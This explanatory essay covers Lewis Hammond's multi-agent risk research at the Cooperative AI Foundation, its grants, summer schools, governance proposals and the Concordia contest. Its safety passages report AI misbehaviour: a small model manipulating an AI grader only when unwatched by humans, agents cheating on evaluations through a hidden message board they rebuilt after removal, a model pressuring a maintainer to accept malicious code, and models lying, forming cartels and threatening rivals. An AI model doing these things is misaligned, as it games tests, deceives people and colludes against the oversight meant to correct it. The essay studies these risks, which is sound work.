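# Lewis Hammond's research direction at the Cooperative AI Foundation and his MATS mentoring on multi-agent risk

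## The foundation, Hammond's role, and his account of multi-agent risk

Cooperative AI is the study of how AI systems can work with one another and with people, and how they might help people cooperate. The Cooperative AI Foundation, a UK charity, funds research in the field and does some of its own. Its research director is Lewis Hammond, a computer scientist who studied at Warwick, Edinburgh and Oxford.

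The Cooperative AI Foundation became public through a commentary in *Nature* on 4 May 2021. On an early web page, the foundation named its backer as the Center on Emerging Risk Research, a Swiss nonprofit that had committed an initial $15 million and has since become Macroscopic Ventures. The foundation's mission was to improve "the cooperative intelligence of advanced AI", meaning roughly the skills that promote cooperation between people, machines and organisations. By spring 2026 the wording had changed, and in the foundation's *Chief Executive Officer* advertisement the aim is to "understand and control the extent to which" AI systems cooperate. The newer wording allows for unwanted cooperation, which is a large part of what Hammond worries about.

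The foundation also worries that its own research could do harm. Understanding other agents can help an AI system deceive them as well as cooperate with them, and a system that can make binding promises can also make binding threats. The foundation therefore favours "differential progress", meaning research that advances cooperative skill faster than skills useful for manipulation or coercion.

Only a third-party career profile, The Org's *Lewis Hammond*, gives a start date for Hammond's job, January 2022. That fits his own *Lewis Hammond* forum profile, where he was advertising for a chief operating officer in mid-2022. He was also acting executive director for a time, and he uses that title in an undated biography on the Foresight Institute's *Lewis Hammond* page. Recent announcements call him research director, not co-director. Norman and Hammond (2025) signed *Thore Graepel Joins Board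 of Trustees* as managing director and research director respectively. Fernández Ashman (2026), in *CAIF Appoints First CEO*, quoted the chair of trustees calling Hammond research director. That September announcement named Brigit Goebelbecker as the foundation's first chief executive, starting in October.

### Aligned agents, bad outcomes

Most AI safety research studies how to make one AI system act on one human's wishes, which researchers call the alignment problem. Hammond is concerned that many agents, even if each is aligned with a different person, can still produce a result that serves those people badly. Sourbut, Hammond and Wood formalized this idea in *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (2024). Hammond conceived the initial direction of the project, and Oliver Sourbut proved most of the bounds.

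Their running example has two self-driving cars, each carrying a passenger. The passenger is the principal, and the car is the agent that acts on the passenger's behalf. Each car picks one of two routes. The Autobahn is worth 6 to a car and the beachfront road 2, but if both cars pick the same route, congestion costs each of them 3 on the Autobahn or 2 on the beachfront. The payoffs are then as follows, with car 1's first:

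| | Car 2: Autobahn | Car 2: beachfront |
|---|---|---|
| **Car 1: Autobahn** | 3, 3 | 6, 2 |
| **Car 1: beachfront** | 2, 6 | 0, 0 |

This is a game in the technical sense, with a set of players, the choices open to each, and a payoff to each player for every combination of choices. Whatever car 2 does, car 1 does better on the Autobahn (3 against 2, or 6 against 0). The same holds for car 2, so both take the Autobahn and get 3 each. This is a Nash equilibrium, because neither car gains by changing its own choice alone. If the cars split up, the average payoff would be 4, and each car could average 4 over time by taking turns on the better road. The game is mixed-motive, like most human dealings, because both cars benefit from avoiding congestion, but each does better if the other is the one to take the worse road.

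If the passengers want exactly what the cars want, each car serves its passenger faithfully and without error, yet the passengers still lose a quarter of what they could have had. Sourbut and colleagues call this a problem of cooperation. A problem of control arises when an agent fails to act on its own principal's preferences. Suppose passenger 1 actually values the beachfront at 6 and the Autobahn at 2, with the same congestion costs. With both cars on the Autobahn, passenger 1 gets −1 and passenger 2 gets 3. Each would have got 6 if car 1 had taken the coast. The traffic is identical in the two cases, but the remedies differ. The cars need a way to strike a deal in the first case, while in the second they have nothing to negotiate over and car 1 only has to learn what its passenger likes.

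Control and cooperation each divide again into alignment (whether the preferences match) and capability (how well the agents pursue them). This gives four measures, each running from 0 to 1. The last column of the table applies the formulas to the first version of the road game, where passengers and cars agree.

| Measure | What it captures | Road game |
|---|---|---|
| Individual alignment | How closely an agent's preferences match its principal's | 1 |
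| Individual capability | How close an agent comes to its best reply to the others' choices | 1 |
| Collective alignment | How closely the agents' preferences match the welfare of the group | 0.35 |
| Collective capability | How far the agents, by working together, climb from their worst equilibrium towards the best outcome | 0 |

To compare two sets of preferences, Sourbut and colleagues put them on a common scale. In their experiments, they subtract a player's average payoff from each of its payoffs, treat the resulting list as a vector, and divide it by its length. Individual alignment is 1 minus half the distance between the agent's rescaled list and the principal's. For the passenger who loves the sea, it is about 0.16.

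The main theorem sets a ceiling on the principals' loss, meaning how far their average payoff falls below the best they could have had:

loss ≤ M + r × [(w₀ − wₑ) + (1 − CC) × (w* − w₀)] + R

M increases as the agents' preferences diverge from their principals' and is zero if they match. w* is the highest average payoff the agents could reach, w₀ is their average payoff in the worst Nash equilibrium, and wₑ is the worst-case average when individual mistakes are also allowed for. CC is collective capability, r converts the agents' payoffs into the principals', and R is a remainder that is zero if every agent's payoffs convert at the same rate. In the road game, M and R are zero, r is 1, w₀ and wₑ are both 3, w* is 4 and CC is 0. The ceiling is therefore 1, which equals the passengers' loss. Perfect control removes the first term but doesn't change the last.

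That last term can be very large. Sourbut and colleagues prove that a game with two players and two choices each can have a single equilibrium that wastes nearly the whole range of possible welfare, even when the agents are perfectly aligned and perfectly capable. In one such game, a prisoner's dilemma, each agent gets 99 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 100 and the other agent gets 0. An agent always scores one point more by defecting, so both defect and each gets 1 instead of 99.

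Sourbut and colleagues also describe solving all four problems as sufficient, in general, for good outcomes, but they qualify this. If the agents match their principals' preferences and are fully capable, alone and together, the result is sure to lie on the Pareto frontier, where no principal can gain without another losing, though it may not give the highest total payoff. The agents may give the principals' interests different weights than the principals' own payoffs imply. For example, a car might treat its passenger's mild preference as a strong one and shift the compromise in that passenger's favor.

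In simulations on small random games, the principals' welfare rose with each of the four measures, and alignment mattered more than capability. Sourbut and colleagues attribute this to how easy it is to coordinate when there are few outcomes. They could estimate alignment much more accurately than capability from observed play. Every principal in the model has exactly one agent and takes no action itself. The theorem shows that good control does not guarantee a good result, but the size of the loss in any real deployment is an empirical question.

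### Three failures and seven risk factors

In February 2025 the foundation published *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a survey of what could go wrong outside toy games. Hammond led, organised and edited the report, and led the part on collusion. It has 44 authors, and according to a note on the first page, authorship does not mean endorsement of every claim, so it is safer to read the report as Hammond's framework than as a consensus of the field.

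The report sorts failures by whether people want the agents to cooperate and how far the agents' goals agree. Miscoordination occurs when agents with the same goal fail to act together. The report defines conflict broadly, as any outcome in a mixed-motive setting that falls short of the Pareto frontier, so the term covers overfishing as well as war. Collusion is cooperation that people do not want, such as between rival sellers. For conflict, Hammond and colleagues cite GovSim, a benchmark in which language models share a fishery, a pasture or a limit on pollution. Even the most advanced models kept the resource from collapse in only 54% of cases. For collusion, they cite German petrol stations, which began to adopt pricing algorithms widely in 2017. Margins rose by 28% in markets with two competitors. This evidence comes from a real market, but the collusion is inferred from prices rather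 than directly observed.

Progress in AI should affect the three failures differently. Hammond and colleagues expect better communication to resolve much of the miscoordination. Conflict and collusion come from a tension between the agents' objectives and what people want from the system, and more capable agents may make both worse.

Behind the failures the report places seven risk factors, which are mechanisms that can operate whatever the agents' goals.

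| Risk factor | Mechanism | Example in the report |
|---|---|---|
| Information asymmetries | One agent knows what another does not | A trading agent trained for profit learned to manipulate a financial benchmark |
| Network effects | Errors and small changes spread between connected agents | News stories lost accuracy as language models rewrote them repeatedly |
| Selection pressures | Training and competition favour bad behaviour | Cooperation failed to evolve among language-model agents |
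| Destabilising dynamics | Agents reacting to one another create feedback loops | The "flash crash" of 2010 on financial markets |
| Commitment and trust | Agents cannot make credible promises, or can make credible threats | The Soviet "Dead Hand" system for automatic nuclear retaliation |
| Emergent agency | A group has goals or abilities that no member has | None involving advanced AI |
| Multi-agent security | Groups of agents bring new attacks and new weak points | Two models combined wrote vulnerable code in 43% of attempts, against under 3% for single models |

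One factor can lead to several failures. If two agents on the same team hold different information, they may miscoordinate. If a buyer's agent and a seller's agent each hide what a deal is worth to them, they may make incompatible demands and miss a deal that would have suited both. The factors also act in sequence. In the report's example, an information asymmetry starts a conflict, destabilising dynamics escalate it, and the lack of credible commitment keeps the parties from settling.

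Where Hammond and colleagues found no suitable case, they ran an experiment. The best known, described in the appendix to *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, concerns driving. They took two copies of GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI language model, and trained them further on different traffic rules. One learned the US convention of moving right for an ambulance, and the other learned an Indian convention of moving left. GPT-4 Vision turned simulated scenes of a two-lane road into text, and each driver model then chose an action such as "move to right lane". The two specialised models failed in 31 of 40 simulations (77.5%), while unspecialised copies of GPT-3.5 failed in 2 of 40 (5%).

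In these figures, a failure means that conflicting moves blocked the ambulance's path. Some summaries wrongly present the figures as crash rates. The experimenters trained the models to be incompatible, so the 77.5% figure is little evidence of how often real vehicles would get in each other's way. The experiment shows that a model can follow its own rules correctly and still fail because of what the other model learned, and that testing either model alone would not have revealed the problem. Hammond and colleagues call it a simple experiment and make no larger claim for it.

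A second experiment bears on safety more directly, since many plans for controlling advanced AI use one model to supervise another. The experimenters trained a small model, Llama 2 7B, on 120 invented documents that mentioned a way of manipulating language models, then gave it the new task of writing film reviews that would score as highly as possible. Without being instructed to, it tried the manipulation about 4% of the time when told that another model would score the reviews, and some attempts worked. It never tried when told that a human would score them.

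### The incidents of 2025 and 2026

By the summer of 2026, the taxonomy could be compared with real incidents. William Anderson, the foundation's research strategist, analysed three of them in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (August 2026). In November 2025 the AI company Anthropic disclosed that a hacking group had used a team of its Claude agents to run an espionage campaign. On 4 August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that Anthropic's Mythos 5, during cybersecurity testing, had pressured the maintainer of a public software project to accept malicious code, and that separate instances of the model had coordinated with one another. A day later OpenAI researchers described how agents under evaluation had coordinated through an improvised message board while attacking Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

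"None of this was unanticipated," Anderson writes, pointing to the report's warning that groups of agents might combine or collude to develop dangerous capabilities or goals. The claim is fair for the espionage case, because the report had described that kind of misuse as a mechanism, with the experiment on combined models as evidence. It fits the OpenAI case less well. The section on emergent agency called its subject "necessarily quite speculative", and a footnote conceded that the writers knew of no case of collective agency among advanced AI agents. The report does not give a probability, a date or the conditions under which agents would start to organise themselves. Almost any trouble among several agents would fit somewhere in its ten categories, which overlap by design. Anderson credits a different work, *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security*, for the more specific warning about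 rogue swarms.

OpenAI believes its agents deferred to one another partly because it had trained them to work as subordinates to a coordinating agent, a kind of cause the report emphasized less. In discussing selection pressures, the report lists competition and human data as the sources of undesirable dispositions, but here training for teamwork also seems to have contributed. The report identified the right families of risk well before most people were looking for them, which is useful for deciding what to study, but I wouldn't call it a forecast.

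Whether these are multi-agent risks is also debatable. Hammond and colleagues excluded any risk that could arise in essentially the same way with a single AI system. The OpenAI agents were trying to get the answers to their cybersecurity evaluation, and a single agent can also cheat on a test. Anderson concedes that agents would probably not have found the message board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat. In the terms of delegation games, this was first a failure of control, because the agents were not doing what OpenAI wanted and used their ability to work together for the wrong end. Human criminals started the espionage campaign, regardless of the agents' own dispositions.

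The agents in the OpenAI case did influence one another. They used methods that others had posted, and some reasoned that they should carry on because their peers were doing so. When OpenAI cleared the message board without noticing what it was, the agents eventually set it up again. Anderson concludes from this that copies of one model in similar circumstances may go wrong together, so a fault that would be tolerable in one agent becomes dangerous in hundreds. He also argues that safety often fails to carry over from individual agents to groups, citing a result by Hammond and two co-authors that agents which each accept human correction can form a group that doesn't accept it.

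Anderson hedges much of this. OpenAI had deliberately switched off monitoring for the evaluations and was using models with weakened refusals on cybersecurity tasks. He calls his claims about the case "somewhat speculative" because nobody outside OpenAI yet knew how much alignment training the models had received, and outside investigations were still under way. It is unclear how strongly bad behaviour spreads between agents, and one study he cites found the spread easy to mitigate at present. Anthropic found that coordinated agents discovered about as many software vulnerabilities as independent ones for the same amount of computation, though Anderson expects coordination to matter more in real attacks. His boldest thesis, that rogue swarms will drift towards more ambitious goals, has mixed support at best, since the OpenAI swarm never pursued anything beyond its test answers. Anderson also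 works for the foundation that published the report, so he has some stake in its having been right.

His last lesson is the hardest to act on, because training against one failure can produce another. After Anthropic trained Claude to resist hostile agents, among other changes, the model began to lie, form cartels and threaten rivals in Vending Bench Arena, a simulated business competition. The behaviour disappeared when Anthropic dropped the training responsible. Developers can catch such trade-offs only by testing agents in groups, as Hammond and colleagues had urged in February 2025. Eighteen months later, Anderson found only two examples of such testing in the documents that companies publish with their models: Vending Bench Arena and some basic tests for Claude Opus 5.

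## Grants, fellowships and summer schools

Hammond spoke at the Cooperative AI Foundation's annual summer school in Toronto in August 2026. According to the foundation's *'Cooperative AI Summer School 2026' Event Recap* (2026), he recommended research on testing agents in groups, which Anderson found few companies doing. He also recommended work on detecting and preventing collusion, and on agentic inequality, which is roughly what happens when some people have better AI agents than others. He said that before choosing a project, researchers should consider how future AI capabilities could change the problem's importance, and whether their results might be dual-use (useful for harm as well as for good) or might worsen the problem they set out to solve.

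### Setting priorities

The Cooperative AI Foundation chooses what to support by importance, neglectedness and tractability. Importance means a likely contribution to the cooperative intelligence of advanced AI, so a result that is important to its own academic field can still score low. Neglectedness means nobody else is likely to do the work. If several groups are competing to solve a problem, the foundation prefers to spend elsewhere, because one of them will probably solve it without its help. Tractability means researchers can expect to make progress on the problem.

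The Cooperative AI Foundation's expectations about future AI affect which problems it funds. In *Research Grants 2025* (2025), the latest of its own calls for proposals, it holds that the most important failures occur between agents with different objectives. It gives less credit to work on agents that share a goal, which fits Hammond's view that miscoordination should ease as AI improves. It also gives less credit to research that depends on features of current systems that the next generation will probably lose.

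The foundation post *Why another round of prisoner's dilemma is unlikely to be helpful*, on which Hammond gave comments, applies the same reasoning to experiments. Language models have been poor at pursuing goals strategically, so a model that cooperates in a simple game may only have failed to identify defecting as the higher-scoring move. A more capable model could behave quite differently in the same game.

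Agentic inequality is the newest of the three topics. Hammond co-wrote *Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin et al., 2025), which the foundation helped to fund. *Agentic Inequality* uses the term for gaps in power and outcomes that could arise when some people or organisations lack access to AI agents, or have worse or fewer of them than others. Access depends on whether a suitable agent exists for someone, and whether they can afford it and know how to use it. Quality includes intelligence, speed, reliability, disposition and the ability to use outside tools. Sharp and colleagues expect intelligence and tool use to matter most, because the first lets an agent do difficult work and the second lets it act instead of only advising. Number matters because many agents can try many approaches at once, although the gains shrink if the agents are nearly identical.

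People have long had unequal access to computers and the internet. Sharp and colleagues think unequal access to agents is different because someone with a thousand agents is directing a workforce, and because agents can compete directly. If a tenant's free agent negotiates with a landlord's expensive one, the difference between the two agents may affect the rent.

There is little evidence yet on how large such effects are. *Agentic Inequality* is a conceptual paper, and its research agenda starts with measurement, for example of how agent use varies with income and how far free agents lag behind paid ones on the same tasks. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) cites early experiments in which weaker agents predictably lost out in negotiations, but leaves open whether this is more troubling than existing inequality. Agents might also weaken online platforms' hold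 over their users. Sharp and colleagues agree that agents could either widen or narrow inequality, since a cheap agent that fills in benefit forms would help poor people most.

The topic also includes outcomes that Hammond's account of multi-agent risk may not cover. A lopsided deal can lie on the Pareto frontier, meaning that the loser could do better only at the winner's expense. Such a deal involves no miscoordination or conflict as his 2025 risk report defines them, and it needn't involve collusion, but many people would still want to prevent it. Hammond's doctoral thesis addressed a related question, how agents with different computing abilities interact strategically.

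### From broad calls to specific ones

The Cooperative AI Foundation initially had no open call. On its early *Announcements* web page, it offered only small grants in urgent or exceptional cases and promised later support for work on "the cooperative intelligence of advanced AI systems". By 2024 its priority areas included detecting and preventing collusion. In that year's strategy, Norman and Hammond wrote of wanting to "control" cooperation rather than "encourage" it.

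The 2025 call was more specific, giving highest priority to defining and measuring two kinds of property in AI systems: capabilities (what a system can do) and propensities (what it tends to do, which the foundation also calls dispositions). Under the heading *Understanding and Evaluating Cooperation-Relevant Propensities*, the foundation asked about traits such as spite and vengefulness. It did not want purely altruistic agents, because it thought few people would deploy an agent that others could easily exploit.

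Another area, *AI for Facilitating Human Cooperation*, covered tools to help people settle high-stakes disputes, such as those over climate change or armed conflict. The foundation complained of many irrelevant applications in this area and ruled out most uses of chatbots and data analysis. It also did not expect to fund work on self-driving cars, except as a test case for something more general. Hammond and his co-authors used them this way in their work on delegation games.

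In June 2026 Hammond announced a joint fund of up to $10 million in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA* (2026). The fund is much larger than the foundation's new grants in 2024, which came to £657,000. Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic funder, runs the call, and ARIA is a British government research agency. The fund's four areas are realistic test environments, the science of agent networks, the infrastructure that lets agents identify and trust one another, and methods for overseeing whole populations of agents. It focuses on interactions between agents with many different owners, a change from the 2025 priorities, which concerned the properties of individual agents.

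Hammond's influence is easier to see here than in most of the foundation's grants. In the Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Fund for Multi-Agent Safety*, the partners name his 2025 risk report as one of three papers that inspired the call. Of the three topics he recommended in Toronto, multi-agent evaluation and collusion fit the fund well. The third, agentic inequality, is not one of the fund's four areas, and the closest item in the 2025 priorities was a line about how asymmetries in agents' capabilities affect cooperation.

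### From application to result

Applicants to the 2025 call first submitted a proposal of at most two pages, a budget and a project length. Internal and external reviewers then invited a small number of them to submit full proposals. These applicants received detailed feedback and could revise their plans before the final decision, while those rejected at the first stage got no feedback. The deadline was in January, and the foundation expected to decide by May. Projects could last up to two years, with overheads of no more than 10%. The foundation's earlier grants ranged from £10,000 to £385,000, with a median of about £150,000.

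The foundation's advisers may apply for grants, in which case external reviewers play an important part in the assessment. This rule matters because the field is small. Four of the twelve awards in the Cooperative AI Foundation's list of grants (2024) went to people whom its website now lists as advisers or affiliates, though some may have taken on those roles after receiving the grants.

One of the four is Vincent Conitzer, who leads the Foundations of Cooperative AI Lab (FOCAL) at Carnegie Mellon University. FOCAL received the foundation's first major grant, $500,000 for 2021 to 2025. The Center on Emerging Risk Research, the foundation's backer, gave the lab another $3 million directly. FOCAL works on the game theory of advanced AI agents. In a 2025 talk, Conitzer argued that AI systems can, by their nature, cooperate in ways that people cannot. Caspar Oesterheld, who was the lab's assistant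 director while a doctoral student, is the first author of a question set that tests how language models reason about Newcomb-like problems, in which another party may have predicted the decision-maker's choice.

Hammond probably had little to do with choosing FOCAL for its 2021 grant, since he appears to have started in January 2022. The undated page announcing the lab lists him as the contact for enquiries, so he may have arrived a little earlier, but that doesn't show he made the decision. It is safer to credit the trustees, who are legally responsible for the charity's spending.

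Cecilia Tilli also contributed a good deal to the later grants. She was associate director for research and grants, and her job included developing the research priorities. She and Rebecca Eddington, the grants and events officer, signed the July 2025 announcement (Cooperative AI Foundation, 2025), which included the following two awards.

Sophia Hatz, a peace and conflict researcher at Uppsala University, received 639,830 Swedish kronor (about £50,000) for 2025 and 2026, the first award on a track for early-career researchers. She is developing ways to measure the capabilities that let an AI system coerce others, and modelling how the risk changes as those capabilities grow. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) received 373,000 kronor (about £29,000) for a preliminary study of how interactions between AI agents could threaten international peace and security. SIPRI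 meant the study to inform diplomats and help design a larger project on international governance, so academic citations would be a poor measure of its success.

Wolfram Barfuss's grant at the University of Bonn had a more conventional result. He gave a foundation seminar on collective cooperative intelligence in May 2022, then won €172,000 for 2023 to 2025 to study when learning agents start to cooperate without their designers intending it. By December 2024, the journal *PNAS* had accepted a paper from the project. Tilli (2025) conceded in *Introducing CAIF's Impact Report* that many projects had not finished and that it was too early to draw conclusions about their long-term effects. The joint fund's first awards were not due until autumn 2026.

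Tilli has since left the foundation's staff. In its advertisement for Goebelbecker's job as chief executive, the foundation warned that its research priorities "may need to evolve", so Hammond's Toronto list may change.

### Summer schools and doctoral fellowships

The summer schools bring new researchers into the field. The 2025 school, in Marlow on the Thames, had more than 65 participants and covered topics from game theory to democratic deliberation, according to *Cooperative AI Summer School 2025* (2025) by David Norman, then the Cooperative AI Foundation's managing director. Hammond spoke about doing effective research, and Tilli about analysing the capabilities and dispositions that matter for cooperation.

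The 2026 school, held in Toronto from 3 to 7 August, was smaller and more advanced. Its 45 participants already worked in or studied cooperative AI, and applicants had to submit a piece of their own writing, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Summer School 2026* (2026). The fee was £275, or £550 with a hotel room, with waivers for people who could not pay.

Participants heard talks in the first part of the week and worked in teams on research proposals in the second. Tilli, by then at another organisation, led a workshop on "theory of change", which means spelling out the steps by which a project would achieve its intended effect. Hammond taught a session on research methods. The teams then put their ideas through red-teaming, a deliberate search for weaknesses. One team planned to study how AI systems with secret loyalties might behave among other agents.

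The winning proposal was about bargaining between two players who each lack some information. The team asked whether changing what the players know could produce a safe Pareto improvement, a change that leaves nobody worse off than they would have been under the original rules. Such changes are attractive because nobody has to predict how the bargaining would otherwise have gone, which helps when a game has several equilibria and it is unclear from theory which one the agents will reach.

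Two members of the winning team, Matīss Apinis and Akash Agrawal, were also among the 14 doctoral fellows the foundation had announced in February (Cooperative AI Foundation, *Announcing the 2026 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows*, 2026). The foundation chose the 14 from 240 applicants for the potential impact of their research, their academic record and their commitment to multi-agent problems. By Tilli's count, the first cohort had 16 fellows from 150 applicants, so the acceptance rate has fallen from about 11% to about 6%.

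Fellows receive money for conferences and computing, and access to the foundation's researchers and advisers. A few of the highest-ranked also get up to $40,000 a year towards living costs, for up to three years. Several projects follow the priorities Hammond set out in Toronto. Aashiq Muhamed at Carnegie Mellon wants to detect collusion from the internal workings of models, since colluding agents may appear to behave normally. *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* (Tewolde, 2026) describes an earlier result from the fellowship, a benchmark called CoopEval that compares mechanisms for sustaining cooperation between language-model agents. CoopEval appeared at ICML 2026, a leading machine-learning conference.

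It is too soon to know how many of these people will stay in the field or what difference they will make. After the 2024 summer school, 74% of attendees said it had increased their motivation to pursue a career in cooperative AI. This is encouraging, but people who apply to such a school are already interested in the field, and their increased motivation may not last.

### Five proposals for governance

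The foundation also tries to influence the rules for how companies deploy agents. In early 2026 it held a workshop in Paris with the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, for 40 experts in policy, law, ethics and technical research. In September the foundation's policy and partnerships manager, Marta Bieńkiewicz, published the resulting proposals in its *New Memo* (2026).

| Intervention | What it would involve |
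|---|---|
| Identify | Standard IDs for agents and registers of models, so that investigators can trace an action to whoever is responsible |
| Evaluate | Tests of how agents behave among other systems, including for conflict, collusion and hostile influence |
| Monitor | Continuous monitoring, with automatic containment that works as fast as the agents do |
| Report | Ways to report incidents before they grow into wider failures |
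| Incentivise | Liability rules, insurance and purchasing standards that reward responsible behaviour |

Hammond was one of the speakers at the Cooperative AI Foundation's online seminar *When AI Agents Meet* (2026), where the foundation presented the proposals on 10 September. Much of the seminar was about the harder problem of who should carry them out, because governments, developers and the companies that deploy agents could each reasonably expect one of the others to go first.

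The OpenAI incident that summer is a useful test of the list. One company owned all the agents, so IDs showing who owned them would have added little. Monitoring might have caught the improvised message board, but OpenAI had switched monitoring off for those evaluations. IDs would be more useful in an online market where agents from thousands of owners deal with one another and a fraud victim may not know whom to pursue.

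### The dual-use objection

The most serious objection to the Cooperative AI Foundation's work is that the skills an AI system needs to cooperate also help it collude, threaten and deceive. Jesse Clifton and Sammy Martin made this argument at one of the foundation's own seminars, *New Directions in Cooperative AI* (2022). They proposed differential progress, the approach the foundation now favours. They said nobody can tell whether progress is differential without a rigorous way to define and measure it, and presented early work towards one. Clifton, then a research analyst at the foundation, is now a trustee and works for Macroscopic Ventures, the foundation's main funder.

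Part of the difficulty is how cooperative intelligence is defined. In the forum post *Cooperative AI*, a member of the foundation's staff defines it as the ability to achieve one's goals in ways that also promote social welfare. By that definition, more cooperative intelligence sounds good almost automatically. But developers train more basic skills, such as predicting what others will do and making credible commitments, and these don't necessarily promote social welfare. A test of how well an agent makes commitments would give the same score to an agent that commits to pay on delivery and one that commits to attack unless it is paid.

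Hatz's project tries to deal with this directly, because some capabilities that make coercion effective are also essential for cooperation. A developer could use a good measure of coercive capability to tell when a model had become dangerous, but someone else could use it to make a model more coercive. The foundation can reduce that risk through what it chooses to fund and publish. The foundation says in its guidance on *Understanding and Evaluating Cooperation-Relevant Capabilities* that it is especially likely to fund measures that separate desirable uses of a capability from undesirable ones.

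A commenter on the forum post pointed out a further worry, that more cooperative AI systems might collude to defeat a safety scheme that would otherwise have worked, such as having one model supervise another. The staff member agreed, and answered that methods for detecting and preventing collusion were among the priorities of the foundation's grant call at the time. That priority is sensible, but detection would have to keep up with the other capabilities the field makes possible.

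The post's more general reply is that others are developing these skills anyway, so the field should study them and try to steer their development. This is plausible. AI companies have strong commercial reasons to build agents that negotiate and persuade, and the foundation's budget is tiny compared with theirs, so its effect on the overall pace of AI progress is probably small. However, the foundation also says it funds work that would not happen without it. It can hold both views only if its grants go mainly to understanding and controlling these skills, and rarely to improving them.

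The record on that test is mixed, though it has improved. Some early grants supported opponent shaping, in which one agent acts to influence what another learns. The researchers wanted to steer both agents towards better outcomes, but a selfish agent could use the same method to teach others to give in. The 2025 priorities lean much more towards measurement. Besides Hatz's project, the foundation gave £74,344 to Mia Taylor at the Center on Long-Term Risk to study whether examples of spiteful and similar behaviour in training data make a model more likely to acquire such goals later.

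The reply also assumes that developers can advance the good uses of a skill ahead of the bad ones. The foundation treats this as unsettled, since its guidance invites research into how far such differential development is possible. Until that is known, the foundation has a fairly strong case for research that measures dangerous skills and a weaker one for research that makes agents better at influencing one another. The realistic test environments in the $10 million fund could serve either purpose, because a simulated market that reveals collusion between agents can also be used to train agents to collude more skilfully.

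## The Concordia contest and the measurement of cooperation

Well before the $10 million fund, the Cooperative AI Foundation helped run a large public test of how well AI agents cooperate. In the Concordia contest, part of the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2024, entrants built language-model agents that had to deal with strangers in unfamiliar scenarios. The proposal, *The Concordia Contest*, presents it as the successor to the 2023 Melting Pot contest, whose agents learned by trial and error.

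The contest had fourteen organisers, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Contest*. Seven of them worked at Google DeepMind, which develops the Concordia software and co-sponsored the contest with the foundation. The foundation's most visible lead was Chandler Smith, then a research engineer there and a MATS scholar, who is the first author of the results paper and wrote the foundation's account of the event. Hammond was an organiser and a co-author of the paper. He also gave a talk at the conference, *Measuring Cooperative Intelligence* (2024), on how and why to measure it.

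### How a simulation runs

Concordia works like a tabletop role-playing game. A language model acts as game master, and the agents play the characters. Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*, describe a process that goes roughly as follows:

1. The game master tells an agent, in ordinary English, what its character can observe.
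2. The entrant's code turns the observation into a prompt. It can add memories, do arithmetic, or have the model first consider what the other characters want.
3. The language model writes what the character tries to say or do. In one scene the fruit seller Maeve Parsnipvale offers bruised apples at one and a half coins each.
4. The game master decides what actually happens, given the state of the simulated world, and tells the characters about it.
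5. The other characters respond in the same way. The buyer, Linnea, holds out for one coin, and Maeve comes down to one and a quarter.
6. At the end, a scoring model turns the outcome into a number, using rules specific to that setting.

Smith and colleagues write an agent's policy as π = LLM(f(o)), where o is the observation and f is the code, or "scaffolding". Entrants supplied only f. Every agent ran on Gemma 2, a small Google model with 9 billion parameters, and could call it only a limited number of times per step. Requiring the same model kept richer teams from winning with a better one.

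### Familiar dilemmas, unfamiliar partners

The organisers wrote five settings, which they call substrates.

| Setting | What happens |
|---|---|
| Reality Show | Contestants talk, then choose moves in games such as the prisoner's dilemma |
| Pub Coordination | Friends with different favourite pubs try to end up in the same one, and a pub may unexpectedly be closed |
| Haggling | Merchants bargain over the price of fruit |
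| Labor Collective Action | Workers can win higher wages if enough of them strike, but each loses pay by striking |
| State Formation | The elders of two villages negotiate an alliance against raiders and must keep their own villagers on side |

A full scenario combines a setting, a strategy for the background characters, and one of two modes. In resident mode, most characters run the entrant's agent and a minority run the organisers' background agent. This tests whether cooperation within a group survives a few outsiders, who may be uncooperative. In visitor mode, most characters run the background agent, and the entrant's agent has to work out how the majority behaves and fit in.

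For the final evaluation, the organisers used 14 scenarios that entrants had not seen, with new partners, places, times and numbers of players. In a few, the partners offered no real opportunity to cooperate, to check whether agents could adapt to that. The five underlying dilemmas stayed the same, so the contest tested how agents handled new versions of known problems more than new kinds of problem.

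### From score to rank

Smith and colleagues first put the scores on a common scale from 0 to 1:

score = (raw result − lowest possible result) / (highest possible result − lowest possible result)

They then ranked the agents mainly by Elo, the rating system best known from chess. They do not print their version of the formula, but the standard one, as in the ranking library Scorio, has two parts. The first is agent i's expected result against agent j, given their ratings rᵢ and rⱼ:

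Eᵢⱼ = 1 / (1 + 10^((rⱼ − rᵢ)/400))

After each comparison, agent i's rating changes by K × (Sᵢⱼ − Eᵢⱼ), where Sᵢⱼ is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and K sets how fast ratings change.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a seller paid 2 coins for a basket of fruit that the buyer can resell for 6, so a sale creates 4 coins of profit to divide. The seller's profit can range from 0, if there is no sale, to 4. Agent A sells at 5, for a profit of 3 and a score of 3/4 = 0.75. Agent B, playing the same seller, sells at 4, for a profit of 2 and a score of 2/4 = 0.5. If the higher score counts as a win, both agents start with an Elo rating of 1500 and K is 32, then A rises to 1516 and B falls to 1484. If B wins the next comparison, it gains about 17.5 points because it was rated lower, and ends up slightly ahead even though each agent has won once. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that Elo can be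 unstable when agents are close, and they checked their rankings with several voting methods.

### Results for 2024 agents

The contest attracted 197 participants, who made 878 submission attempts, and 25 teams entered a final agent. The average score was 0.426, less than half of what was possible. Results varied widely by scenario, and in one the average approached 0.9.

In the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Concordia Contest* (2025), Smith reported that 15 entries beat the best ready-made agent, but in the results paper's statistical analysis, only five did significantly better than the "rational agent" baseline. The top entry had an Elo rating of 1588 against the baseline's 1477, which on the standard scale means winning about 65% of comparisons between the two.

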